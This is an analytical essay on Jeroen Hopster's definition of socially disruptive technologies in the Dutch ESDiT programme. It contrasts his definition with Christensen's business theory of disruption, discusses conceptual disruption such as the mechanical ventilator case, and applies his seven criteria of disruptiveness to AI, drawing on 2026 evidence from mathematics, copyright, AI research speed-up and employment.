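# Socially disruptive technologies: Jeroen Hopster's definition and its use in the ESDiT research programme

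## Disruption in business and why ESDiT needed another concept

A socially disruptive technology plays a major part in breaking down some settled arrangement in society, such as a norm, an institution or a shared concept. Jeroen Hopster, then a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, gave the term this meaning in *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021). The definition affects which technologies ethicists choose to study. They will mostly study products that disrupt a market if it is too narrow, but nearly every invention of any consequence will qualify if it is too wide.

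Hopster wrote the paper within Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. The University of Twente was the main applicant, with the philosopher Philip Brey as leader. Six other institutions take part, including the universities of Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven. The Dutch education ministry awarded the programme €17.9 million through Gravitation, its scheme for fundamental research. ESDiT was the first philosophy project to win Gravitation funding. According to AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, a job advertisement for the programme, the institutions' matching funds bring the budget to €27 million.

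ESDiT rests on the claim that technology challenges our basic concepts and values, and that researchers must update these before they can use them to study technology. Brey made this claim in the University of Twente's announcement of the award, *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. The programme's abstract, TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, lists autonomy, responsibility, democracy and naturalness among the concepts at stake. For instance, asking whether an AI system undermines its users' autonomy assumes that "autonomy" has a clear meaning. If the technology has made that meaning doubtful, researchers need to clarify it before they can answer the question.

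The ESDiT programme had its name before it had a definition of "socially disruptive technologies". TU Delft's *TPM participates in new Gravitation programme* (2019) already used the term for innovations that could bring major changes to everyday life and that raise complex moral issues. That was enough to describe a grant but not to tell one technology from another. The word "disruptive" also already had a technical meaning, which came from a business school.

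### Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School set out to explain why leading firms in computers, retail and steel kept losing their dominant positions even though they were widely praised as well managed. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) recounts his explanation, which is based on a difference between two kinds of new product.

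A sustaining technology improves a product in ways that existing customers already value. Established firms tend to outcompete newcomers with such technologies, because they know those customers and earn good margins from them. A disruptive technology is at first worse by the same measures, and existing customers turn it down. But it may be smaller, cheaper, simpler or more convenient, so it finds its first buyers at the bottom of the market or among people who previously bought nothing of the kind.

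Established firms usually leave that fringe alone, which is reasonable from their perspective because the margins are lower, the market is small and their best customers have no use for the product. Meanwhile the technology improves, often faster than customers' needs grow. Eventually the newcomer's product is good enough for the mainstream, and it still has the advantages that attracted the fringe. Both firms then pursue higher profits. The newcomer moves up-market, the established firm retreats to the most expensive tier instead of competing for the cheaper ones, and the newcomer ends up leading the market.

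Hopster illustrates the sequence with the floppy disk. Small floppy disks did not at first perform better than existing products, but they took a growing share of the market and eventually exceeded what the original customers required. Christensen and colleagues describe the same pattern in disk drives, where newcomers led the development of small, light and rugged models while established firms languished or failed.

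Management scholars dispute how often the pattern occurs. Christensen and colleagues report that earlier forecasts based on the theory were right in four of six industries. They also cite a 2015 study by King and Baatartogtokh, who consulted experts on 77 of Christensen's cases and argued that many do not fit the theory's conditions.

Christensen's theory is strict enough to exclude Uber. Fortune (2015) reported his view, from an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, that the ride-hailing company was not genuinely disruptive. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is Uber disruptive?* (2015), found the question almost strange, since any cab driver would say yes. But Christensen was using the word differently from cab drivers, and his theory does not consider how much upheaval a firm causes. Hopster reports that Christensen's reason was that Uber's services are largely in keeping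 with those of the traditional taxi business. The theory requires a disruptor to start with an inferior product and a neglected fringe of customers, and a firm that sells much the same ride starts with neither. In Christensen and colleagues' view, Airbnb is closer to the model because it first appealed to travellers who could not afford a hotel and thought a stranger's spare room better than nothing, and only later drew more demanding guests.

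Christensen also came to doubt the phrase "disruptive technology". Engineers at the computer maker DEC could design personal computers, but the company did not make them a priority because their prices and margins were low. By 2006 Christensen had concluded that disruption had always been "a business model problem", and he preferred the term "disruptive innovation". The same invention could be sustaining or disruptive depending on how a company used it. RCA put transistors into products for its existing vacuum-tube markets, which made them a sustaining innovation, while Sony used them disruptively in pocket radios for teenagers who had never owned a radio. The older phrase remained in use, which Hopster considers somewhat unfortunate, and philosophers of technology adopted it even though Christensen had largely abandoned it.

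### The business sense and the social sense

Much of what people call technological disruption has little to do with how businesses fare. Hopster's examples are working from home by video call, keeping up friendships online and the changing style of political communication on social media. In these cases, technology upsets daily routines and basic social and political practices. Hopster calls this wider phenomenon "technosocial disruption" and distinguishes it from Christensen's concept of disruption in four ways.

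| | Disruption in business (Christensen) | Disruption in society (Hopster) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Markets and industries | Any part of social or human life, including norms, institutions and concepts |
| Usual evaluation | An aspiration | An open question: good, bad or mixed, depending on the context and the group |
| Type of value | Prudential: it serves someone's interests | Often moral: it raises questions of justice and of how people should live |
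| Fit with ordinary speech | Poor: the theory excludes cases such as Uber | Closer: it covers most of what people call disruption |

Companies and regulators have evaluated disruption differently. Until 2014, Facebook's internal motto was "move fast and break things", whereas the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act used "disruption" for risks to society that call for caution. Hopster doesn't define disruption as good or bad, since a single technology can help one group and harm another.

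The contrast between the business and social senses of disruption is a little overdrawn. "Aspiration" describes the talk of technology companies better than it describes Christensen's theory, which began as an account of how great firms fail. Andy Grove, then chief executive of Intel, reportedly sought advice on how to fend off disruption. The social sense also doesn't match everyday speech exactly. Dictionaries define disrupting as throwing into disorder or stopping something from going on as usual, and Hopster grants that people often judge such processes negatively. A concept that leaves open whether disruption is good or bad therefore departs from ordinary usage, though less than Christensen's does.

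Market disruptions can also raise moral questions. In a follow-up article, *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, Hopster (2022) points out that Uber did away with standard taxi fares and made the supply of cars in an area depend on demand, which affects fairness and equal access. The distinction between prudential and moral value therefore holds only as a general tendency. The business theory has no way to account for such effects because it classifies innovations by their route through the market.

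### Earlier attempts to widen the idea

Carlsen, Dreborg and colleagues used the phrase "socially disruptive" more than a decade before Hopster, in *Assessing socially disruptive technological change* (2010). They wanted to guide decisions about potentially disruptive technologies, which is hard because technology and society change each other. They proposed four principles for such guidance and found that no available method satisfied them. The method they outline combines expert groups who assess how a technology might develop, scenarios of how the surrounding world might change, and seminars designed to make people take several possible futures seriously.

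Their sense of the phrase is close to Hopster's, judging by two examples that Hopster takes from them. Airliners improved step by step, with no radical change in industrial production, but brought major changes to society. Anti-lock brakes and the self-supporting car body required radical changes in the car industry of the 1970s, but drivers noticed little and society hardly changed. A technology can therefore radically change an industry without greatly changing society, or the reverse, so a theory of one kind of change cannot serve as a theory of the other.

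Beth-Anne Schuelke-Leech (2018), in *A model for understanding the orders of magnitude of disruptive technologies*, tried to connect the two. A first-order disruption, in her terms, is a localised change within a market or industry. A second-order disruption spreads through many industries and substantially changes social norms and institutions. In Hopster's summary, technologies that are disruptive in the second-order sense have four marks:

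1. They are dynamic developments of fundamental technologies, not tied to one place, and often combine many individual technologies.
2. They have applications across different industries.
3. They reorganise social and institutional norms, operations and production well beyond a single market.
4. They do not drive growth across the whole economy by themselves, but may combine to produce a Kondratieff wave, a cycle of economic expansion and decline that lasts for decades.

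Hopster calls this the most comprehensive account up to that time and keeps the two orders. First-order disruption does not fully match disruption in Christensen's sense, although the 2021 paper equates them. The 2022 article counts Uber as a first-order case, but Christensen denied that Uber was disruptive. "First-order" is better understood as any disruption that stays within one market, however the newcomer entered it.

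Schuelke-Leech measures how far a disruption spreads. Hopster objects that she overlooks how deep it goes, including what technologies do to human knowledge and cognition, to moral norms and values, and to basic categories of thought. The mechanical ventilator, a piece of hospital equipment, put pressure on the distinction between being dead and being alive, which shows why reach alone is a poor guide. The criticism is strongest where it concerns concepts. Schuelke-Leech did look beyond industries and institutions, since her third mark includes social norms.

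In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), legal scholars Liu, Maas and colleagues objected to lawmaking that treats each new use of AI as a separate problem. Their examples include deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos made with AI. Virginia banned their use for non-consensual pornography in 2019, and California and China followed with their own bans. The scholars argued that such laws address symptoms but not the more general problems that digital technology poses for the law.

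Hopster sets out their alternative, a model with two phases. The disruptive moment comes when a technology makes new actions possible, people take them, and the resulting behaviour counts as a legal problem or hazard. The law then develops, is replaced or breaks down. It can develop in several ways, because AI may leave gaps that need new rules, make it unclear how existing rules apply, give those rules the wrong scope or make them obsolete.

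Hopster finds that this model lacks an account of disruption itself. Liu and colleagues held that what makes something disruptive "is never going to be precisely definable", because the notion is too fuzzy and too dependent on context. Hopster replies that a complex notion can still have a definition, and that a shared one would connect scattered work in law, business and ethics. The legal scholars' model does work without a definition, though, because lawyers can begin from behaviour that the law handles badly and need not ask whether the technology behind it is disruptive in general. Ethicists who want to compare a ventilator with a social network have no such starting point, so a common definition is more useful to them.

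Hopster rejects the option of leaving "disruption" to business scholars and using "transformation" instead, as some scholars of innovation and of AI already do, even though this would avoid a dispute with Christensen. His main reason is that people already use "disruption" in the wider sense in ordinary speech. If scholars gave the word up, they would have nothing to offer people who call social media or AI disruptive without meaning that it began with an inferior product.

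Two sources support the claim about usage. EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices, catalogues a 2020 study under the title *Disruption by technology*, and the entry applies the word "disruption" to military affairs, democratic debate, social norms, identities and the law. Christensen and colleagues counted 66,773 general-interest articles between 1993 and 2016 that mentioned disruptive technology or disruptive innovation, against 133 in academic management journals. They complained that popular writers apply the terms to any newcomer that hopes to shake up an industry.

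Still, a popular term that people use this loosely may be a poor foundation for a theory, and Christensen and colleagues warn that indiscriminate use makes it harder for researchers to build on earlier work. Hopster's other reason, that "disruption" and "transformation" serve different purposes, carries more weight with a philosopher. Hopster and Maas describe the two concepts as closely related but different in scope. A transformation is a lasting change in the structure of society. "Disruption" draws attention to the rupture while that change is under way, and to the uncertainty about what form things will take.

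## What Hopster means by a socially disruptive technology

Hopster defines a socially disruptive technology (SDT) as one that plays a major role in technosocial disruption. He defines a social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or an entrenched state of affairs in society. Norms, institutions, concepts, values, practices and relationships can all break down. This meaning is close to the Latin root *disrumpere*, "to break apart". Hopster notes that the sixteenth-century surgeon Thomas Gale wrote of a wound "disrupted or broken", as distinct from a mere cut.

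The contraceptive pill is a good example. In the 1960s it gave women a reliable way to delay or avoid pregnancy. As van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues recount in *Introduction*, the first chapter of ESDiT's 2023 textbook, family sizes then changed, and the share of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women could get the pill. People also married later, including those who never took the pill. Other social factors contributed, but the definition only requires the technology to play a major role.

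An SDT doesn't have to start the disruption. A virus set off the Covid-19 pandemic, but vaccines, contact-tracing apps and video calls shaped much of what followed. Hopster thinks technological and social causes are usually too entangled for a strict separation to be very useful. This view is realistic, but it doesn't specify how large a technology's role must be to count as "major".

Hopster also uses "social" broadly, to cover any domain of human life, including an individual's thinking and senses. A brain implant that altered how its user experienced the world could be socially disruptive even if the user's dealings with other people stayed the same.

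Van de Poel and colleagues word the definition differently. For them, social disruptions are changes that stop important aspects of human society from continuing without change, "thereby generating disorder or upheaval". They distinguish three overlapping domains:

- **The human:** people's bodies, capabilities and self-understanding. An artificial womb, for instance, might one day separate pregnancy from the female body.
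- **Society:** institutions and shared practices. Banks that use AI to decide who gets a loan may harm disadvantaged groups more than the average citizen.
- **Nature:** other animals and the environment, which gene editing and climate technologies could alter.

A footnote in the printed textbook extends "social disruption" to nature itself, with climate change and the loss of biodiversity as examples.

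Under Hopster's wording, an orderly replacement of one institution by another could count as a disruption, but the textbook's wording also requires disorder or upheaval. Without that condition, any change would count, because any change stops something from continuing without change. The phrase in the textbook's glossary, "continuing as usual", is better than "continuing without change".

### Disruptors, disruptees and potential

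Hopster borrows two terms from Christensen: the disruptor, which sets off a disruption, and the disruptee, which is disrupted. A technology can be either, since new technologies often make older ones obsolete. Nuclear technology disrupted both engineering and society by creating a new engineering field and transforming warfare and international politics. Airliners and anti-lock brakes, examples Hopster takes from Carlsen and colleagues, show that a technology can disrupt one without the other, and only the airliners count as socially disruptive.

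Hopster also distinguishes disruption, which has already happened, from disruptiveness, a technology's potential to disrupt. A definition that covered only past effects would include the printing press and electric lighting but exclude technologies whose effects are still to come. Ethicists using it would have little to offer anyone deciding what to do about a new technology. Hopster therefore counts AI, the gene-editing technique CRISPR-Cas9 and the artificial womb as emerging SDTs.

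Counting potential disruption makes the label harder to test. If a technology has disrupted nothing after ten years, its advocates can still say the disruption is coming. Hopster acknowledges the related problem that forecasters may hype some technologies and overlook others.

### Disruption, transformation and revolution

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, define a transformative change as one that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because health care and trade now depend on it so heavily that removing it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed how great powers think about war. Electricity was the broader change because it affected nearly every part of life, while nuclear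 weapons mainly affected a few domains. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also consider how extreme a change is, and they place the agricultural and industrial revolutions above both.

Disruption, in contrast, describes how a change unfolds, and Hopster associates it with speed and unexpectedness. A slow series of small improvements could thus transform a society without disrupting it. A disruption could also end without causing lasting change. The concept has a practical advantage because people can recognise a disruption as they live through it, whereas they may have to wait decades to learn whether a change is irreversible.

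Hopster doesn't fully separate the two concepts, however. He includes irreversibility among his seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is, so a lasting change scores higher than a temporary one. Not all researchers associate disruption with speed, either. Hopster cites Suarez and Oliva's typology of changes in the environment in which organisations operate, where disruptive change is infrequent and intense but develops gradually.

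Disruption differs from revolution in the role of intention. The philosopher Robert Baker, in his work on moral revolutions, emphasises activists who set out to change a society's morals, whereas a moral disruption can happen without such a plan. Hopster suggests calling a radical change a revolution when people pursuing a goal are the main force behind it, and a disruption when the main force is technology developing with a momentum of its own. He recognises that many episodes will involve both, because activists use technology too.

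### Deep disruption and the mechanical ventilator

Hopster calls a disruption deep when it affects people's basic concepts, deeply held values or understanding of themselves. He found such disruptions missing from Schuelke-Leech's account of how widely a disruption spreads. One of his examples is the mechanical ventilator, which affected the distinction between life and death and is a popular case in the ethics of technology.

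In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) reconstruct the case in stages, using a simplified history. Before the 1950s, doctors treated a person who had stopped breathing as dead and a person with a beating heart as alive. The two tests almost always gave the same result, because the heart stops soon after breathing does. Once ventilators were in use, a patient who could not breathe unaided might still have a beating heart, and so was dead by one test and alive by the other.

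Experts resolved the conflict by redefining death as the loss of brain activity. They then needed a term for patients who were dead by the new definition but whose hearts were still beating, and the concept of "brain death" provided one. The need was urgent because organs deteriorate quickly once the heart stops, which made these patients the best candidates for organ donation.

| Patient | Before ventilators | After ventilators arrived | After death was redefined |
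|---|---|---|---|
| Breathes unaided, heart beating | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| On a ventilator, heart beating, brain active | No such patients | Unclear | Alive |
| On a ventilator, heart beating, no brain activity | No such patients | Unclear | Dead ("brain dead") |
| Not breathing, heart stopped | Dead | Dead | Dead |

This is a case of conceptual disruption, which van de Poel and colleagues define as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it. Often people no longer know how to apply the concept. The textbook distinguishes three kinds:

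- **A gap:** no existing concept fits. People get upset when someone kicks a humanoid robot, as if it were a person, yet they also expect engineers to design it responsibly, as they would a product.
- **An overlap:** two conflicting concepts both seem to fit. A genetically modified tomato is both natural and artificial.
- **A misalignment:** a concept still applies but no longer serves people's values. If responsibility requires control, then perhaps nobody is responsible when an autonomous drone attacks civilians by mistake, and many people find that unacceptable.

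Marchiori and Scharp report that Hopster treated the ventilator as an overlap, while the philosopher Guido Löhr treated it as a gap. In their reconstruction, both were right, but about different stages. Marchiori and Scharp prefer the term "conflict" to "overlap" because concepts can overlap harmlessly, as when a brown dog falls under both "brown" and "dog".

Marchiori and Scharp also reject uncertainty as the mark of conceptual disruption, because each can occur without the other. When astronomers proposed that there were planets around other stars, everyone agreed that these were not "planets" as then defined. A new term was needed, but nobody was unsure how to use the old one. Conversely, when physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011, they were very unsure what to conclude, but the cause was a badly attached cable and no concept was disrupted. Marchiori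 and Scharp therefore define conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme.

Their examples show that uncertainty and conceptual disruption can occur separately, but their definition is very wide. It covers the discovery of a new species or the invention of a new material, which they class as mild disruptions because only a name is missing. The ventilator was different because doctors had to decide how to treat patients before they could agree on how to classify them. The textbook's narrower definition captures that difference better, even if it misses some cases.

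Conceptual and social disruption can also occur separately. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) give the example of the Archaea, a group of microbes that biologists came to recognise as a separate kingdom, which changed a basic scheme of classification without affecting society. They also concede that some concepts that technology is said to disrupt were never stable. People have always argued about what it means to be human, and it was arguably never clear where the body ends, a question that artificial wombs now make pressing. These cases fit poorly with Hopster's definition, which requires a stable arrangement to break down. It would be more accurate to say that technology has forced people to settle a question they could previously leave open.

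### Disruptive for whom?

According to Hopster, whether a technology is disruptive depends on the society, industry and group of people it affects, so no technology is disruptive in itself. Better battery storage could relieve power shortages in poorer countries, for example, but would make less difference where the supply is already reliable. Design and use also matter. Van de Poel and colleagues point out that blockchain, a type of shared digital record, can help people evade taxes or help African farmers register their land.

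Hopster allows that some technologies, such as deepfakes and care robots, would be disruptive in almost any society. In his 2022 article on the ethics of disruptive technologies, he accepts talk of "inherently disruptive" features as a simplification that is strictly false but often useful. This simplification supports one of two starting points for ethical work.

Researchers can start from a technology or from a disruption already under way in society. If they start from a technology, they look at its features, ask what it might disrupt, and consider whether engineers should build it and how. If they start from a disruption, they might take China's social credit system and ask what part sensors and big data analytics play in it. They usually find several technologies involved instead of one, and they focus more on laws and institutions than on engineers. Hopster considers both approaches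 legitimate, but the second fits his definition better because it begins with the social arrangement that is breaking down.

If disruption is relative to a status quo, someone has to choose the status quo. Van de Poel and colleagues warn that philosophers of technology have too often assumed their own, usually Western, society, and they don't claim to have escaped this bias themselves. Some cultures don't distinguish the natural from the artificial, for example, so a technology that blurs the two disrupts nothing for them. The bias can also hide disruptions elsewhere. In many African countries, political debate takes place on foreign-owned platforms with weak national oversight, which raises doubts about who belongs to the "public" in a democracy. And in Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, robots that crowd out human company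 threaten personhood.

Judgements of whether social disruption is good or bad also vary. In 2021 Hopster left the question open and added that the judgement may change over time. Van de Poel and colleagues apply the term both to the pill, which they consider a change for the better, and to social media, which they consider a change for the worse. However, their phrase "disorder or upheaval" already has negative connotations, and Hopster has since moved towards a more negative view. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) hold that SDTs characteristically count as bad to some extent, even when they lead to progress.

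### Green energy, wastewater and the limits of the definition

Hopster counts a technology as socially disruptive if it upsets "some important equilibrium", even though every SDT also sustains some practices. Green energy qualifies because it upsets societies' reliance on non-renewable fuels, which dates from the Industrial Revolution. It also keeps much as it is, because it lets people continue to live energy-intensive lives without greatly altering the global carbon cycle.

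Wastewater treatment is Hopster's example of the opposite, a socially sustaining technology (SST). Modern life would be radically different without it, but the technology has not changed radically in a century and mainly keeps existing practices going. A technology can therefore have a great influence on society without being disruptive. Hopster applies this classification only to "our present era", which suggests that a technology can be disruptive when it is new and sustaining once people have come to depend on it.

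Hopster counts green energy as socially disruptive because it upsets at least one important equilibrium, but excludes wastewater treatment because it predominantly sustains existing practices. These are different tests, and a technology could meet both. Green energy may do so, since it mostly sustains the way of life of a household that runs the same appliances on solar power but disrupts that of a coal-mining town. Hopster doesn't explain which test takes priority or how to weigh one group's status quo against another's.

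The first test alone excludes few technologies, because most technologies of any consequence upset something and Hopster gives no rule for which equilibria are important. ESDiT seems to have applied the label broadly in its early work. In the Social Trends Institute interview *What Do Disruptive Technologies Disrupt?*, programme leader Philip Brey describes SDTs more loosely than Hopster does, as technologies that change life well beyond the domains they were designed for. He says the programme had by then identified sixty, including smart grids, sensors and smart materials, and that some would have a much broader impact than others.

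A list of sixty technologies is not much help to an ethicist who has time to study three. Hopster responds that social disruptiveness is a matter of degree, so the definition can admit many technologies as long as there is some way to tell the highly disruptive ones from the rest.

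## The seven criteria of disruptiveness, with AI as the test case

Hopster's 2021 paper gives seven criteria for judging how disruptive a technology is, which he worked out with the philosopher Julia Hermann. All seven concern the technology's effects:

1. **Depth:** how far they reach into basic concepts, deeply held values and human capacities.
2. **Range:** how many areas of life they touch.
3. **Valence:** how strongly people judge them to be good or bad.
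4. **Ethical salience:** how serious the moral questions are that they raise.
5. **Uncertainty:** how hard they are to foresee, classify and judge.
6. **Pace:** how quickly they arrive.
7. **Reversibility:** how hard they are to undo.

Each of the seven criteria contributes to disruptiveness, but none is a necessary condition. A technology is more disruptive the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. Two technologies can therefore be disruptive in different ways. The criteria have no fixed weights. Hopster calls depth a core criterion and reversibility arguably a subsidiary one, but says little about the relative importance of the other five. He also leaves the list open, and other philosophers have since adapted it.

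Hopster writes that a technology need not meet every criterion to count as an SDT, "though some certainly do" have to be met. This makes some criteria necessary conditions, which fits poorly with his other remarks. He doesn't say which criteria these are, but depth is the most likely candidate, since it is the only one he calls core without hesitation.

Hopster classed AI as an emerging socially disruptive technology in 2021 without scoring it on each criterion. His remarks about AI mostly concern depth and ethical salience. Applying the other criteria to AI, or any of the seven to evidence from 2026, goes beyond his paper.

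### Depth

Genome editing is deeply disruptive because it raises questions about the boundaries between species, the finality of extinction and how far people should enhance themselves. The floppy disk disrupted an industry, but it didn't challenge basic concepts, change the nature of work or affect political structures.

Hopster wrote in 2021 that AI challenges the concepts of agency, responsibility, intelligence and reasoning, which people had long believed to be uniquely human. Five years later, mathematicians faced this challenge in practice. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge's announcement was four pages long, and the formal proof was 17 million lines of computer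 code. It is unclear who the author of such a proof is.

Companies disagree about whether an AI can be an author, and so do mathematicians. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Most publishers reject AI authors, following the Committee on Publication Ethics. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the committee rejects them because an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, also reserves authorship for humans. Some mathematicians did not sign it because they would credit an AI system that had generated a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's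 position as a political statement, not a consequence of a universal concept of the author.

The dispute resembles the case of the mechanical ventilator. Authors used to both produce their proofs and answer for them, so it rarely mattered which of the two made them authors. An AI model can now produce a proof but, on the publishers' view, cannot answer for it. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, would count as the author the person who can answer for the text, even if a machine did much of the work. If most people come to agree, the concept of authorship will survive in a more precise form. This would still count as disruption for van de Poel and colleagues, who allow that people may respond to a conceptual disruption by keeping or sharpening the concept.

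An unusual byline is not always evidence of depth. OpenAI published a paper on a geometry problem of Paul Erdős with "OpenAI" as its only author, and OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Computational Complexity that the result was an achievement of the whole company. The question of how to credit a large team would arise without AI, so listing Claude as an author is a greater departure from convention.

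### Range

Some technologies are very disruptive in one domain and have little effect elsewhere. Exoskeletons, wearable frames that support the body, could change how armies operate by giving soldiers more strength and endurance, but Hopster saw less promise for them outside the military. He expected blockchain to affect finance, government administration and industrial production, so it could cause second-order disruption in Schuelke-Leech's sense.

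AI easily matches blockchain on this criterion. It has unsettled copyright as well as mathematics. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI*, 2026), the legal scholar So Yeon Kim writes that generative AI undermines a longstanding premise of US law that authorship is inherently human. AI has also entered medicine. Bjerre cites a 2026 trial in which the diagnostic accuracy of 70 clinicians rose from 75 to 82 per cent when they used AI as a second opinion.

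The medical example shows that people can use a technology in a domain without disrupting it. AI improved the doctors' work in the trial, but the way that work was organised didn't break down, because the doctors kept responsibility for their diagnoses. A count of disrupted domains should therefore include copyright and mathematics but not this trial.

Comparing AI with exoskeletons also unfairly favours AI, because "AI" names a whole field of engineering while an exoskeleton is a single kind of product. In his 2022 article, Hopster distinguishes a field's techniques, the artefacts engineers build with them and the applications of those artefacts. He introduced these levels to sort ethical questions, but they would also make comparisons of range fairer. An exoskeleton should be compared with a product such as a diagnostic assistant, and AI with another field such as gene editing.

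### Valence

The artificial womb scores high on valence because it could disrupt family structures and gender roles, which matter to many people. Hopster expects them to judge this disruption either very good or very bad. Better batteries are a major innovation used in countless devices, but few people have strong feelings about them. Hopster suggests using the intensity of people's emotional disturbance as a measure of disruptiveness. The measure applies to positive and negative feelings alike, which is consistent with his view that disruption can be positive or negative.

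Mathematicians' feelings about AI were intense in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger, and Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* quotes one mathematician who speaks of a "profound spiritual crisis". Others had mixed feelings. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he fears for mathematicians' jobs, but argues that they shouldn't preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

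A dispute at the California Institute of Technology gives a rough measure of the division. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, students there planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, and Anthropic agreed to provide $1 million in computing credits. One of the organisers said that 2,000 mathematicians signed an open letter against the event and the same number of people applied to take part or judge. After talks, organisers and critics agreed by late September on a new format in which teams would look for new proofs of old results. Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician who helped bring them together, said they had disagreed less than early reports suggested.

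The episode shows strong valence in one profession, one that AI had affected unusually directly. It also shows how quickly feelings can change once people talk to each other, which makes them an unstable measure. The result also depends on whose feelings count. Batteries score low among people with reliable electricity, but people who live with power shortages may care about them a lot.

### Ethical salience

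People can feel strongly about a technology that raises no hard moral questions, so Hopster treats ethical salience separately. Genome editing scores high on it because it provokes heated moral debate about human enhancement. Single-serve coffee capsules disrupted the coffee market in the 1990s and affected jobs and plastic waste, but how easily people can make coffee has little bearing on the quality of a society.

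AI clearly scores high on this criterion, and would even if algorithmic bias, Hopster's example, were the only issue. More recent writers have added others. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) mentions the finite resources that AI consumes and the threat to skilled people's livelihoods. Critics of the Mathathon feared that AI companies would unfairly take credit for the work of talented undergraduates.

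Hopster's way of measuring ethical salience is more doubtful. He writes that the amount of ethical reflection a technology invites can indicate how disruptive it is. But ethicists write about technologies that are in the news, that they can get funding to study or that raise interesting puzzles. Sex robots, another of Hopster's examples, may attract more philosophical papers than a change in logistics that affects far more people. ESDiT makes the problem worse. If the programme pays philosophers to reflect on a technology because it seems disruptive, their papers will count as evidence that it is.

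Hopster also describes ethical salience in terms of dilemmas, conflicts between values and issues that existing ethics is badly equipped to handle. Researchers could ask how many such problems a technology creates and how serious they are, rather than how many papers discuss it. This would remove the circularity, but someone would still have to notice a problem before counting it. Van de Poel and colleagues' warning about Western bias applies here, because disruptions that few ethicists study would continue to score too low.

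### Uncertainty

Hopster includes several kinds of uncertainty in this criterion. People may be unable to predict a technology's effects, partly because it combines with other technologies and with social trends. They may also be unsure which concepts apply or what is right. Unlike the first four criteria, this one has no pair of contrasting examples.

AI produces all of these kinds, and even experts with privileged access are uncertain about what it is doing now. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. But METR reported that much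 of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what to conclude from it.

Some of the public's uncertainty comes from company secrecy rather than from the technology itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Such secrecy makes a technology harder to anticipate, but this difficulty would disappear if the company published more.

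The uncertainty criterion overlaps with others. The dispute over authorship counts towards depth because authorship is a basic concept, and towards uncertainty because it is unclear how to apply that concept. Moral confusion counts towards both uncertainty and ethical salience. Hopster calls the criteria "interlocking", so he doesn't present them as independent, but adding up the scores would count some facts twice.

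### Pace

Hopster calls pace a defining aspect of disruption, which he contrasts with gradual change. Only the pace of social change is directly relevant to his criterion, so an assessment of AI should separate it from the pace of the technology.

AI is improving very fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's measurements of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In the same update, results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered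 none of them useful.

Mathematics changed almost as quickly. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures measure disclosure, so part of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more open about using AI. But if a new norm of disclosure formed within four months, that would also be a rapid social change.

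Evidence about employment is much less clear. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible. The studies use different measures in different countries, so both could be right. But given this evidence, the rapid improvement of AI models isn't enough to justify a high score for pace in the labour market.

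The printing press is a harder case because many of its effects took generations, though Hopster lists it among his historical SDTs. *Death of the work, long live the author?*, an announcement by ISHTIP, a society for the history of intellectual property, includes printing among the technologies that shaped modern copyright law. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s, but the first copyright statute, Britain's Statute of Anne, dates from 1710.

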